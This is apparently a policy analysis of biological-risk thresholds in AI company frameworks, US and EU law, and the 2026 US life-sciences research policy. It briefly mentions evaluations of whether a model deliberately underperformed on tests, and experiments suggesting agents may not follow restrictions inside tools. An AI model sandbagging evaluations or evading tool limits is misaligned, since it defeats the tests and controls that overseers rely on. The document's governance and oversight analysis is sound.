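A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough to release. OpenAI requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the Critical level, whether or not it plans to release the model. Google reviews the remaining misuse risk only for releases outside the company. OpenAI's stricter rule makes sense if the main worry is theft of the model or misuse by an employee. Google considers its ordinary controls on staff, such as background checks, adequate for now.

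### What competitors do

Google decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by comparing it with a world without generative AI. When Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it also considers which other models people can already use. If a rival's public model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards, Google reasons that releasing its own would probably add little risk. This is true of a single release, but if five companies reason this way, the first to release a poorly protected model makes the other four releases easier to justify.

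Anthropic changed its policy in February 2026 because of a similar problem. It had previously committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever other companies did. The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic does not firmly commit to following the industry recommendations if other companies don't. Its plans and recommendations differ most on new weapons. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong case that even well-resourced attackers would not become significantly more likely to cause harm with such weapons. Anthropic itself plans to extend its existing protections to more uses and to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the most worrying threats.

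Anthropic argues that if careful companies paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. The concern is reasonable, and Anthropic has also made some commitments that apply if it is confident its competitors are doing the same. The drawback is that a rival's behaviour can now affect what happens when an Anthropic model crosses a threshold. Koessler and colleagues wanted companies to set their limits in advance partly so that commercial pressure could not change them later.

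### Who decides that a model has crossed

Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Google comes closer to a numerical rule with its "alert thresholds", which it bases on test results, expert assessments and other information. A model should reach the alert threshold some time before the critical level. Once it does, staff, with outside experts where needed, examine how close the model is to the critical level.

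If experts conclude that a model is still far from the critical level and its risks are acceptable, Google may move the alert threshold. Suppose the threshold is 60 percent on some test and a new model scores 65. If the experts find that the model is still far from the critical level, the company might raise the threshold to 75. This is sensible if the test has become too easy. But a company in a hurry could raise the threshold for every new model, and outsiders would need to see the reasons for each change to judge whether it was justified.

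In July 2026 Helen King, a Google DeepMind vice president, said that none of the company's models had yet reached the critical level and that Google would not launch one that did without appropriate safeguards, according to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026). On 30 September, Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that the company was withholding its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for now. This decision is not in itself evidence that Argon crossed a biological threshold, because a company may restrict a model for other reasons, such as its hacking ability. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, contains separate assessments for the critical and tracked levels and covers testing by outsiders and the possibility that the model deliberately underperformed.

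Most of these decisions still depend on the company's own judgement. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent review, welcomed the tracked level but found the new governance section thin and external accountability limited. Anthropic has gone somewhat further. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, has been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). The trust is part of Anthropic's governance, but it has less reason than a product team to want a quick release.

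### Claude Opus 4 and precautionary activation

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stronger set of protections designed for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use biological weapons. Ho and Berg, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, quote the company's explanation that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". Anthropic later gave the same reason, saying that the model had improved so much on its tests that the company could no longer confidently rule out this kind of help.

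Anthropic currently lists classifiers among the protections. These are separate AI models that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Trusted users can get exemptions. The company also pays outsiders to find weaknesses and secures the model's weights against theft. When it released Opus 4, it published a redacted version of its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) to argue that the safeguards met the company's own standard.

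In precautionary activation, a developer decides based on how likely the model is to cross the threshold and how bad each possible mistake would be, without waiting for evidence that the model has the ability in question.

Suppose that leaving a dangerous model unprotected would be 20 times as bad as putting needless safeguards on a harmless one. If p is the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, the expected harm is 20p without safeguards and 1 − p with them. The developer should add safeguards when 20p is larger than 1 − p, which means p is above 1/21, or about 5 percent. If the first mistake were only four times as bad, the cut-off would be 20 percent. Someone has to choose that ratio, as with the cut-off for a risk score, and an estimate of p for a biological threshold is also largely expert judgement. The phrase "cannot rule out" specifies neither the ratio nor p, so two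 companies could use it for very different levels of doubt.

Like the rule that Anterola and colleagues proposed for biology, this approach gives a company that wants to avoid safeguards a reason to pay for better evidence. However, a company that has already added safeguards has less reason to find out whether it needed them. Anthropic described adding them for Opus 4 as "precautionary and provisional", but its policy 14 months later was to maintain or improve the same protections. Those protections may well be justified for today's more capable models, but nobody had to establish that Opus 4 crossed the threshold, so regulators can learn little from the episode about where the threshold lies.

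### OpenAI's decisions

In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, OpenAI announced that it expected upcoming models to reach the High level and described the safeguards it was developing. In July 2025, it treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology, although the company lacked definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI later treated other models the same way.

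When a company announces that it expects a model to cross a threshold, it gains time to build safeguards, which can take longer than testing a model. It can also act more easily on incomplete evidence, since it has already told the public that a crossing is likely. A company should not wait for a confident date because forecasts can be too late, as they were when forecasters expected models to match the best virologists only after 2030.

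OpenAI has since used the same reasoning for hacking. After tests and expert assessments, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a model. It had rated earlier models no higher than High. Precaution is more burdensome at the Critical level because the framework requires safeguards during development as well as before release. If OpenAI reached the same conclusion about biology, it would need to restrict its own researchers' work with a model that might not be dangerous.

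Precautionary activation suits models that a company runs on its own computers, because the company can add a classifier and loosen it within days if it blocks too much harmless research. For a design tool that its developers want to make publicly downloadable, precaution would mean delaying publication or restricting access, which would burden legitimate users much more than an occasional blocked request.

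### Warning levels below the threshold

Anthropic's decision about Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 shows how hard it is to establish that a model has crossed the higher threshold, which covers new weapons. The company concluded that the model had crossed only the threshold for known weapons, but it still introduced protections for both.

The second threshold describes a team completing a whole project, from design to use, but testers can examine only harmless substitutes for parts of it. They would need convincing evidence about every part to show that a model has crossed the threshold, but they can conclude that it has not if the model falls short, or the evidence is unclear, on just one important part. Even honest assessors will therefore tend to conclude that a model is below the threshold.

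Companies can also change a threshold's wording. On 26 May 2026, about two weeks before it released Mythos 5, Anthropic revised this threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". A company should improve its definition of a danger as it learns more, but revising it so close to a major release makes it harder for outsiders to be sure that the company set the threshold before reaching its verdict on the model. Companies could address this by assessing the next model under both the old and new wording and publishing both conclusions.

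A vaguely worded threshold may also cover too many models. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons refers to significant help but does not specify a baseline. A strict reader might apply it to any model that explains existing science much better than a textbook, while a lenient one might first want to see beginners succeed in a laboratory with the model's help. The difference currently has little practical effect because Anthropic already applies the associated protections, but it would matter a great deal if a law used the same words to decide which models a company may release.

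One remedy is to keep the highest thresholds and add intermediate warning levels based on things a developer can measure, such as how much time a model saves or how often a person has to correct its work. Suppose a company divides a project into six parts and tests a harmless version of each. It decides beforehand to seek outside review if the model halves the time experts need for three parts, and to apply the protections for the higher threshold if it does so for five. A model that halves the time for five parts but fails completely at the sixth would then trigger the stronger protections, although it would still be below a threshold that describes the whole project.

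This would make partial evidence a reason to act, and the company would have committed to acting before it saw the results. It would still require judgement, since someone has to choose the parts, the halving and the numbers three and five. One part may also matter far more than the others, so a model that helps with five easy parts may add little to the danger. Specialists could give the parts different weights, but they would probably disagree about the weights, as they did about the measures for research projects in Greene and colleagues' study.

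Of Google's two additions, the alert threshold is closer to a warning level because it indicates that a model is approaching the critical level. The tracked level is for a smaller kind of harm, so a model could reach it without being partway to enabling a severe attack. Google has committed to reviewing the remaining risk when a model reaches either one, but it requires a safety case only at the critical level.

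### Scientists who publish their own tools

An academic group usually has no safety team to run such tests and no separate committee to overrule the people who built the model. Its researchers gain from publishing quickly, and other scientists expect them to share the code and weights so anyone can check the results. The group may treat the release decision as one of several steps before submitting a paper, while at Anthropic the decision involves months of work.

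In March 2024, protein designers made the best-known attempt to fill this gap by publishing voluntary commitments. These include evaluating systems before release, which Pannu and colleagues mention, and buying synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. The second commitment is specific, and a supplier's invoice could show whether a laboratory kept it. It also applies when a computer design becomes physical material, so it is useful even if nobody can judge the risk of the software.

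The promise to evaluate is much harder to check because it comes with no capability threshold. A signatory could claim to have kept it after holding a half-hour discussion or after paying for laboratory tests. If an evaluation found something worrying, the signatories would have to decide for themselves how worrying it was and what to do. The commitments do show that many leading scientists accept a duty to check for risks before they publish. A funder could build on that by specifying what an evaluation must include, and signatories would find it awkward to object.

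Some developers, including those of the open version of ESM3, have made a safety decision before training by leaving out data. The developers of Evo, a family of models trained on DNA from many organisms, excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. Excluding data allows a small group to publish a model openly without running a monitoring service for years afterwards. It also makes the model less useful to scientists who study those viruses for good reasons. As the Frontier Model Forum warns, users may be able to recover some of what developers filter out, so data exclusion is not enough on its own.

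These developers have no threshold for deciding when to exclude data. They have to decide before the model exists, and afterwards they cannot easily find out how capable it would have been with the excluded data, because training a second version for comparison would create the model they wanted to avoid. They must therefore rely mainly on specialists' views about which data are sensitive, with some help from experiments on small models or harmless data.

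### The argument over managed access

Managed access means that developers give a tool, or its most sensitive functions, only to users they have checked. They might run it as an online service and log its use, or send the weights to approved laboratories. NTI favours this approach for biological AI tools, but Rivera doubts that it suits the tools available now.

One argument for managed access is that it allows intermediate levels between full release and none. If developers can only release a tool to everyone or keep it to themselves, any threshold has a very large effect, and they will resist a strict one. With managed access, a tool with modest abilities could be open to all, a more worrying one could require a university account, and only the most sensitive would need a detailed application. If specialists later decided they had misclassified a tool, its developer could change the conditions,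 provided the weights had not already spread.

Putting a tool behind an application form achieves little while anyone can download a similar one. Checking users is also slow. A laboratory that spent half an hour on each of 2,000 applications would need 1,000 hours, more than half of one person's working year. Scientists at less well-known institutions, or in countries where the developer has few contacts, might find it hardest to get approval. These drawbacks are easier to justify for a future tool with a demonstrated dangerous ability than for dozens of current tools whose risk nobody has measured.

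Both positions allow restrictions on a sufficiently dangerous tool, so they are closer than they first appear. But they have not agreed on how dangerous a tool must be before it is restricted. Some groups will also need a working system for applying restrictions before a tool reaches that point, since nobody can build one in the week between discovering a dangerous ability and publishing a paper. A shared service that checked each scientist once, for many tools, would reduce the burden on any single laboratory.

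Large companies already use managed access for general-purpose models. In May 2026 OpenAI announced Rosalind Biodefense, a programme that helps trusted developers build defences against biological threats, and described its purpose in *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*. Google is giving more trusted researchers, governments and biosecurity organisations access to its models and agents. According to Axios, Google counts these as low-risk restricted releases and may allow one without a full capability assessment if its reviewers find the remaining risk acceptable. The companies can pay staff to check users, while a university group would probably need outside money to do this.

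### Agents that operate biological tools

The companies apply their thresholds to their general-purpose models, and academic groups that do evaluations test their own biological tools. Neither approach necessarily covers an agent that operates such a tool. Suppose reviewers set a cut-off at solving 50 percent of a set of harmless design problems. Graduates solve 15 percent with a new tool, because few of them can work out how to run it, and 20 percent with an agent that has no specialised tools, so both pass by staying below the cut-off. When the agent runs the tool for them, the graduates solve 65 percent, which is above it.

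The Frontier Model Forum proposes in its July 2026 brief that developers evaluate agents and tools together, including how well agents choose tools and carry out long sequences of work. Developers can't test every combination, because ten leading agents and 1,000 tools make 10,000 pairs, or about five million combinations if each agent can use two tools together. They would have to concentrate on a small set of powerful tools, probably one that specialists had picked. An index such as RAND's could supply the list, if RAND were willing to share it privately with the companies.

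Agents also make it harder for companies to group the people they are worried about by skill. A design tool that only experts can run falls under a threshold for experts, but a good enough agent could run it for novices, which makes the tool relevant to a threshold for novices too. The Frontier Model Forum expects that agents may eventually carry out parts of this work with little human involvement. An uplift trial would then not measure what agents can do on their own.

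The Forum cites recent experiments suggesting that restrictions inside individual tools are unlikely to be enough, because agents may not follow them. It suggests combining several safeguards, such as extra authorisation for high-risk work, records of which tools an agent uses, and human review. Monitoring has to cover the whole sequence of an agent's actions, since each step may look harmless on its own.

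The company that runs an AI agent is usually in the best position to monitor its use of biological tools. The company can see which tools the agent is using and change its permissions at any time, whereas a university cannot watch what people do with a tool they have downloaded. It would make sense for the company to repeat tests of the agent and tools together whenever it releases a stronger agent. If both the agent and the tool are free to download, no one can monitor their combined use, so developers would have to test them together before releasing either.

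## Thresholds in law and in the oversight of research

A company can rewrite its own safety policy, as Anthropic did about two weeks before it released Claude Mythos 5. Laws can make such changes harder, but the main AI laws in California, New York and the European Union cover large general-purpose models and almost no specialised biological tools. Rules on publicly funded research apply to many of the laboratories that build those tools, but the US rules issued in July 2026 mostly do not cover the software.

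### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Each must publish a safety framework describing the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than a billion dollars in damage. The incident must also be of a kind the law lists, which for biology means that the model gave expert-level help in making or releasing a weapon.

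This definition sets the size of the harm but not its probability. One lawyer might read "foreseeable and material" as a chance of one in 100 a year and another as one in 100,000, so 50 deaths is not a complete risk threshold as Koessler and colleagues use the term. The company chooses the rest, including which abilities are worrying, how to test for them and where to set the cut-off. California then checks whether the company published its framework and followed it, and can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

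Penalising companies for breaking their own rules gives them a reason to write vague ones. Suppose one company promises extra safeguards for any model that at least doubles beginners' success rate in a trial, and another promises them for any model that gives "significant uplift". Both companies then find that their models raise the success rate 2.1-fold, and release them without the safeguards. The first company has broken its promise, but the second can argue that a 2.1-fold increase is not significant. A legislature could reduce this problem by requiring companies to state a test, a baseline and a decision rule for every threshold they publish, even if they still chose the values.

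New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature first passed a version with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries. The version later agreed with the governor uses California's definition, which sets the figure at 50. Lawmakers made the change to match California's rules, not in response to new evidence about AI. Matching is a reasonable way to choose the number, since nobody can measure what it should be.

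There is no federal equivalent. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a congressional briefing updated on 16 November, notes that Congress has enacted no law giving agencies broad powers over AI. One Senate bill would have the standards agency NIST develop tools for evaluating AI, and another would add engineered biology to the next official assessment of biological threats. Both bills will lapse in early January unless Congress passes them first.

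### The European rules

The EU AI Act sets its threshold for the most capable general-purpose models at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's. The law presumes that a model above this threshold poses "systemic risk", and the developer must assess and reduce the risk, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later.

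A code of practice, which companies may sign to help show that they comply, explains what this means for biology. It names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as one of four risks that every signatory must assess. Its description covers models that significantly lower the barriers for attackers or significantly increase the impact of an attack, the two dangers that Sandbrink distinguished.

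Signatories to the code must define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. They must also state in advance how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable. This is more demanding than California's law because a company must always have a threshold that its newest model has not reached, even after that model has passed every existing test. But the code sets no cut-off for biology, so two signatories can still choose different ones.

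### Why specialised tools fall outside these laws

Most biological AI tools use far too little compute to be covered by California's or Europe's thresholds. The protein model xTrimoPGLM-100B was well above the 2023 executive order's threshold for biological models, but it used about 170 times less compute than California's threshold and about 17 times less than Europe's. University groups also do not meet the $500 million revenue threshold.

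A much larger biological tool would probably not be covered either, because these laws apply to general-purpose models. California's definition requires a model to be trained on broad data, designed to produce general output and adaptable to many different tasks. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. A tool that produces only protein sequences would be unlikely to qualify. The EU Act also exempts models developed solely for scientific research.

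An annex to the EU AI Act lists what the European Commission may consider when it designates a model as a systemic risk, and gives biological sequences as an example of a relevant type of input or output. However, the Commission can designate only models that are already general-purpose.

These laws can still affect how people use a specialised tool. If a large company's agent can operate a small protein design program, the company has to consider that ability when it assesses the agent, although the program's developer has no such duty. If the agent is also small, or these laws do not cover its developer for some other reason, nobody has to assess the combination.

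### From lists of pathogens to consequences

Research rules can fill part of this gap. In May 2024, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) issued a policy on biological research that could be misused or could produce a pandemic pathogen. One of the policy's two categories of research relied on a list of dangerous agents. The policy encouraged institutions to oversee in silico research that could lead to models for designing such agents, but did not require a review.

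*Implementation Guidance for the United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual* (2024) set 6 May 2025 as the date the 2024 policy would take effect. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order calling for the policy to be revised or replaced within 120 days. The replacement took more than 14 months. OSTP approved the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) on 20 July 2026, and the White House released it on 28 July.

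The new policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous. The ban covers projects that seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more harmful, making it spread more easily or bringing back an extinct one. It applies only if the work also "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The policy's public health example is a surge in hospital admissions large enough to impair the health system.

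Research that only might lead to one of these outcomes is called potential dangerous gain-of-function research. The government can fund it only after a new independent board reviews the project to make sure it does not meet the definition of the banned research.

The US health department (HHS) describes the change as a move from "a limited list of pathogens" to the possible consequences of research. Pannu and colleagues had also criticised such lists. The disadvantage of dropping them is that a laboratory manager, who can check a name against a list in a minute, must instead use judgement to predict the consequences of an experiment.

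To help with that judgement, the policy defines research as having the potential for an outcome if people with relevant expertise would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that are "technically possible, but highly unlikely". A cautious reviewer might still regard a 1 percent chance as non-trivial, while another might set the minimum at 10 percent. Expert reviewers already disagree about the same projects, and this wording will do little to reduce that disagreement.

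### What the policy does about work on computers

The policy's full rules apply to a computational design once someone plans to make it. They cover any proposal that includes plans to create or modify a dangerous agent that "is the result of in silico research", so a laboratory cannot avoid them by having software do the design work.

The rule for the software itself is much looser. The policy says "purely computational (i.e., in silico) research" may include the "development of computational models and software" or their use to "design novel forms of biological agents". Such work "is not prohibited by this policy unless it involves an entity of concern". Entities of concern are countries, institutions and individuals that the government will list for security reasons.

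The only threshold for purely computational work therefore depends on who takes part. If two university groups train identical models, and one has a partner at a listed foreign institution, the government can fund only the other group, however dangerous the model is. This threshold is easy to check, but it does not measure what a model can do. It may keep sensitive work away from rival states, but it does not restrict a model that an American group develops alone and publishes for anyone to download.

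Research that is "not prohibited" may still carry duties under the policy. The policy counts bioinformatics as life sciences research, and requires universities with federal life-science funding to check all such research against its definitions. A group training a model on viral sequences might have to state in writing that its project is not dangerous gain-of-function research. The group could argue that the definition covers only research "with a biological agent", and that a file of sequences is not one. Agencies could settle this by adding a sentence to their guidance.

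The policy also requires OSTP to set up an interagency group to "monitor advancements at the intersection of biological sciences and artificial ...". Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* describes it as a new oversight body that will review how researchers use and develop the technology. That seems to overstate the group's role, since the policy gives it no power to review a project or delay a release. The policy also sets no deadline for the first meeting, does not require public reports and does not specify what findings would lead to new rules. If the group adopted if-then thresholds like those RAND has proposed, it would at least have specific findings to watch for.

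The independent review board may also have trouble with computational work. The policy lists the fields the board's members should cover, from molecular biology and clinical medicine to law enforcement, ethics and cybersecurity. Neither AI nor computational biology is on the list, although the board can add other fields. It will probably need several AI experts, since more of the proposals it sees will start with a design made on a computer.

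### How the government has applied it so far

The policy gave agencies until about 18 October 2026 to create the review board and until about 17 November to issue guidance to universities. Another passage gives agencies 180 days to issue guidance, which would run to mid-January 2027. Universities have the same 180 days to set up their own review groups.

So far, the main practical effect has been to keep research on hold. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of medical research in the United States, had already paused projects under the 2025 order. Its notice to grant holders, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), states that the pause will end once the guidance and the review board are in place. Harvard Medical School's list of rule changes for its researchers, *Immediate*, with entries up to 16 November, still described the flagged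 projects as paused and told institutions to keep watching for guidance.

*美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that 40 projects were paused and that about half involve tuberculosis. Critics object that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. Some of the other paused projects study antibodies and have no direct connection to a pathogen. The pauses show how much research agencies can pause when they apply broad wording quickly, but they are not evidence of how the new board will decide, because agencies chose the projects before the new policy existed.

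The government moved much faster on a related rule. On 5 November, the White House released a policy on synthetic DNA that requires researchers with federal life-science funding to buy only from certified suppliers, which screen customers and the sequences they order. NIH published its guidance eight days later. According to Harvard Medical School, researchers must comply by 13 July 2027 for DNA and by 11 October 2027 for laboratory machines that make it.

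NIH had an earlier version of this rule to build on, which helped. The new rule is also far easier to turn into instructions, because an invoice shows whether a supplier was certified, while no comparable document shows whether an experiment could have significant negative consequences for society. The Congressional Research Service points out that the DNA policy places its duties on suppliers and their customers, and not necessarily on developers of design tools. Like the research policy, it applies when a design is about to become physical material.

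### Scientists' objections and officials' replies

Some scientists who want tighter controls still dislike the wording of the new U.S. policy on risky pathogen research. In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026), Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford University who has long argued for stricter rules, says the policy could be applied in ways that range from "too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks the government intends to "put a chill on all kinds of research" related to infectious diseases.

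The penalties make a chilling effect more likely. A researcher or university that breaks the rules can lose its current federal funding and be barred from new life-science grants for up to five years. The policy also makes compliance a condition of payment under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for money. An honest mistake should not lead to liability under that law, but a researcher who is unsure what "non-trivial" means may still choose another topic rather than risk losing up to five years of funding.

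ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from the health department's preparedness office, says the policy replaces several "complex and subjective policies" with "a single, clear standard". Putting the rules in one document, under one board, should reduce confusion about which procedure to follow. The claim that the standard is less subjective is harder to accept, because both of its main tests, how likely an outcome is and how serious the consequences would be, depend on a reviewer's opinion.

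Other critics worry about the research the country would lose. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) and other outlets that shutting down some of the broadly defined categories would "impede our ability as a nation to address infectious disease threats". Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather the government invest in safer facilities and training. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), the consultant Brenna Doran asks what gap in existing safeguards another committee would fill.

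The health department says the policy preserves work on vaccines, treatments and diagnostics. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, says the "overwhelming majority" of biomedical research brings enormous benefits, and that only work with extraordinary risks will get the highest level of scrutiny. A footnote in the policy partly supports these assurances, since it requires reviewers to weigh possible medical benefits against possible harm. Much therefore depends on how the board applies that footnote. If it publishes reasons for its first 20 or 30 decisions, researchers will have a much better idea of where the threshold is. The policy requires a public report only once a year, and the board may leave out sensitive details.

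Doran's question has a fairly clear answer for biological AI tools. No federal rule required anyone to review a dangerous model before its developers published it, and the new policy did not change that. The new policy did drop the 2024 policy's advice that institutions oversee such models, putting the monitoring group in its place. Nearly all the published objections are about laboratory work, perhaps because the exemption for computational research leaves tool developers little to object to.

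The government also relies heavily on researchers' own statements. Each lead researcher must declare whether a proposal falls under the definitions, and the board may audit up to a quarter of the proposals declared to fall outside them. These audits are a poor way to catch one dangerous project, because even at the full rate a single wrong declaration would escape three times in four. They can still expose careless institutions, since a university that made ten wrong declarations would have only about a 6 percent chance of escaping audit on all ten.

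### Review before funding and before release

In a white paper for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), Rivera proposed two reviews, one before funding and one before release, that would apply only to narrowly defined in silico pathogen research. The 2026 policy requires no review at either point unless the project includes laboratory plans or a listed foreign partner.

| Project | 2026 policy | EBRC's proposal |
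|---|---|---|
| A group trains a model to predict a dangerous trait in viruses and plans no laboratory work | can be funded, with no review before release | review before funding and before release |
| A group trains a general model of protein shapes | can be funded, with no review before release | probably outside the narrow definition |
| A group uses an existing model to redesign a virus and plans to make the result | banned or sent to the review board, depending on the risk | the laboratory rules would still be needed |

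A narrow definition suits a field in which most work is harmless. If reviewers had to examine every project that used protein data, they would spend most of their time on medicines and enzymes, and each review could delay a grant by months. But a general model may have a worrying ability that nobody intended, and the second review would miss it if it covered only projects that had gone through the first. A funder could close that gap by asking every developer a few questions before release and sending only the worrying answers to the reviewers.

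The two reviews also need different kinds of threshold. Before funding, there is no model to test, so reviewers can judge only the data, the aims and the team's plans, and they need a good description of what counts as a concern. Before release, the developers can test the model, so reviewers could use a numerical cut-off if a suitable test existed. For now, reviewers would mostly have to rely on descriptions at both stages, but a funder could pay for tests as part of the grant, which would give academic groups the money and a reason to run them.

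Federal review would not cover privately funded work. The policy only encourages institutions without federal funding to follow similar procedures, and its drafters acknowledge that stopping all dangerous research would require a new law. Foundations and companies can adopt safeguards without waiting for legislation, and NTI has written a framework for funders. A foundation could, for example, withhold the last part of a grant until the developers had completed a risk assessment. A group could avoid one strict funder by taking its project elsewhere, but a standard shared by the 10 or 20 largest funders of such tools would be much harder to avoid.

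### Making a threshold binding

The thresholds that Berke and colleagues at RAND proposed in December 2026 will not bind anyone until a government or funder gives them legal or contractual force. There are several ways to do this, and they don't all need the same kind of threshold.

| Route | Existing example | Threshold it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Law on AI developers | SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act | a number to decide who is covered, and a description of the danger |
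| Condition of a research grant | the 2026 research policy | a description that reviewers interpret |
| Rule on what laboratories may buy | the November 2026 DNA policy | a fact that an auditor can check, such as a supplier's certificate |
| Ban on certain partners | the clause on entities of concern | a published list |
| Voluntary standard | the protein designers' commitments | either kind, though most use descriptions |

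A law that can fine companies needs to let them find out beforehand whether it applies to them. Legislators therefore have good reason to use compute and revenue to decide which companies are covered, since engineers and accountants can check them, even though neither measures danger. Once a company is covered, the law can describe the danger in words and leave the details to the company or a regulator.

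A grant condition can be less exact. A funder may turn down a project for many reasons, and if reviewers misread a description, the project is usually delayed or its plan revised. The 2026 policy weakens this advantage by attaching severe penalties to a description. It would be fairer to reserve the five-year ban for facts that an auditor can establish, such as a missing review or a false statement about partners, and to let the board settle honest disagreements about risk.

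A mandatory review of biological AI tools before release could combine measurement with expert judgment. A few checkable facts, such as training on certain restricted data or a score above a set level on an agreed test, would trigger a review. Specialists would then decide from a written description whether the model was too dangerous to release openly. The first cut-off could be low, since it would lead only to a review, but specialists who can block a release should have to give reasons and allow an appeal.

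Those who set a legal threshold must also be able to change it. From January 2027, a California agency must recommend each year whether to update SB 53's definitions of the models and developers it covers, though the legislature would have to make any changes. The European Commission can amend the EU's compute threshold itself. OSTP has to review the US research policy only once every four years. The National Academies' broad conclusion about what biological tools could do was out of date after about 18 months, so a test score written into the US policy could be obsolete well before the first scheduled review.
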